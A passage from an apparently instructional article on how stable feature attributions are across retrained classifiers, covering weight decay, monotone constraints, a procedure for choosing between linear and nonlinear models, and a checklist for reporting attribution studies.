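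The hundredfold improvement from weight decay is probably exaggerated. Weight decay shrinks the slopes, and smaller slopes differ by smaller amounts even if their signs and relative sizes are just as unstable. Sign agreement is better evidence because it ignores scale. On a loan dataset, stronger weight decay and lower curvature also improved sign agreement on the top five features.

The choice of attribution method mattered too. The table gives sign agreement on the top five features before and after retraining, for ReLU networks with a decay of 0.001:

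| Dataset | Slope | SmoothGrad | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Adult income | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

SmoothGrad gave the steadiest attributions on every dataset, but the study didn't test faithfulness. In the tests by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad had the worst fidelity. The networks were small, with five layers of 50 units. Each retrained network started from the same random weights as the original, so the results don't show how steady the attributions are when the seed changes, only when the data does.

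Meyer and colleagues advise using as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and fine-tuning the old network instead of retraining from scratch. Both have less obvious drawbacks. A penalty can make a weight stable but wrong, as in the earlier example, where ridge estimated a true weight of −0.5 as +0.08. Fine-tuning keeps the new network close to the old one, so it can also preserve any accidental reliance on one correlated feature over another. The applicant gets consistent reasons, but a fresh training run might have given different ones.

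Adversarially robust training, which uses slightly altered inputs chosen to mislead the network, also makes slopes smoother. Wang and colleagues compared the slope at an image with the slope at the nearest point where the predicted class changes. In a linear classifier, the two slopes are identical. For ImageNet networks, the average distance between the two slopes was 8.48 after standard training and between 0.41 and 2.25 after robust training. Smaller slopes could also account for part of this drop. Robust training takes a lot of computation because every step includes a search for misleading inputs, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

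### Building the sign into the model

A developer who already knows whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction can constrain the model to be monotone in that direction. With this constraint, the main attribution methods can't assign the feature opposite directions, and retraining can't reverse its direction.

An additive model's logit is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. Each curve can still rise and fall, so the model also needs monotone constraints to ensure that each feature's effect has a single sign.

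*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, the source of the user study described earlier, also compared the accuracy of such models on eight public datasets about credit and bankruptcy. It used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. The additive risk models it compared also had monotone constraints.

| Model | Typical AUC below unconstrained boosted trees |
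|---|---|
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.002 |
| Additive risk model, one layer | 0.011 |
| Additive risk model, two layers | 0.017 |
| Logistic regression with no negative weights, raw features | 0.340 |

On this kind of data, monotone constraints barely lower AUC. Removing interactions lowers it by about 0.01, and linearising the additive models lowers it by about 0.003 more.

The gap of 0.340 in the last row implies an AUC of at most 0.66, because no AUC can exceed 1. That is very poor for credit data. A likely reason is that this model could not use any raw feature for which a higher value means a lower risk, such as income. The comparison didn't include an ordinary logistic regression, which can give such a feature a negative weight, so the last row doesn't show how much AUC is lost by using a linear model.

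A constraint can impose the wrong sign even when the developer has checked the data. In the earlier sensor example where x2 picks up half the signal as well as the noise, high readings on x2 go with the positive class, so a developer might require its weight to be positive. But its best weight is −2, and the best weight the constraint allows is zero. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, the constraint lowers the correlation between the score and the signal from 1 to 0.45.

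Constraints also do harm when an effect really changes direction. If both low and high blood pressure are dangerous, a model whose risk can only rise with blood pressure will underestimate the risk for patients with very low readings. Its attributions will be stable and faithful to the model, and retraining will not reveal the mistake, because every retrained model has the same constraint. Average accuracy may barely change if such patients are rare. The developer should therefore also fit an unconstrained model and look for groups of cases where its predictions are clearly better.

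### Choosing between a linear and a nonlinear classifier

When explanations matter, a developer can start with the simplest model and add complexity only where it improves the predictions:

1. Decide how much accuracy the application can give up, before fitting anything. A lender might set the limit in extra defaults or wrongful refusals, which are easier to weigh than AUC.
2. Fit an ordinary logistic regression and a well-tuned nonlinear model, and compare them on the same held-out cases. If the logistic regression is within the limit, use it, and check its signs with the bootstrap and several penalty strengths.
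3. If it falls short, add curves for individual features, and then a few named interactions. Impose monotone constraints only where there is a reason from outside the data. Stop once the model is within the limit.
4. If only a flexible nonlinear model is good enough, retrain it at least ten times and compare the attributions on the same inputs. If features that appear in explanations change sign, deploy an average of the models' logits, or explain correlated features as a group.
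5. Test the final model's attributions by changing features and rerunning it. If people will use the explanation as advice, show them the output after specific changes they could make.

The procedure favours logistic regression because its attributions need no approximation, its training has a single best solution, and its individual predictions were steadier than a network's in Miller and Blume's tests.

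For photographs and audio, a developer can usually go straight to the fourth step, because a weighted sum of pixels can't recognise a dog. A linear probe on a network's activations doesn't avoid the problem, because although its weights are easy to read, they apply to features that are still nonlinear functions of the pixels.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the estimator's random seeds but not how much attributions vary across retrained models. Their worked example, a credit-risk model with 14 features, reports an infidelity of 0.012 but omits the stability measure that the checklist also calls for. The 0.012 is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the infidelity of an explanation that assigns zero to every feature.

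A shorter list covers the choices that most often change a sign:

- The output explained, such as the log-odds of default.
- The baseline, meaning the reference case or the background rows, with their number and how the analyst chose them.
- The method, including its sample size or number of steps, and whether its numbers are slopes or contributions.
- Sign consistency across inputs, as the shares of inputs on which each named feature has a positive, negative and zero attribution.
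- The retraining spread, meaning how often each named feature kept its sign, over how many retrained models, and what differed between them.
- The faithfulness test, including which features it changed, by how much, and how a random or all-zero explanation scored on the same test.
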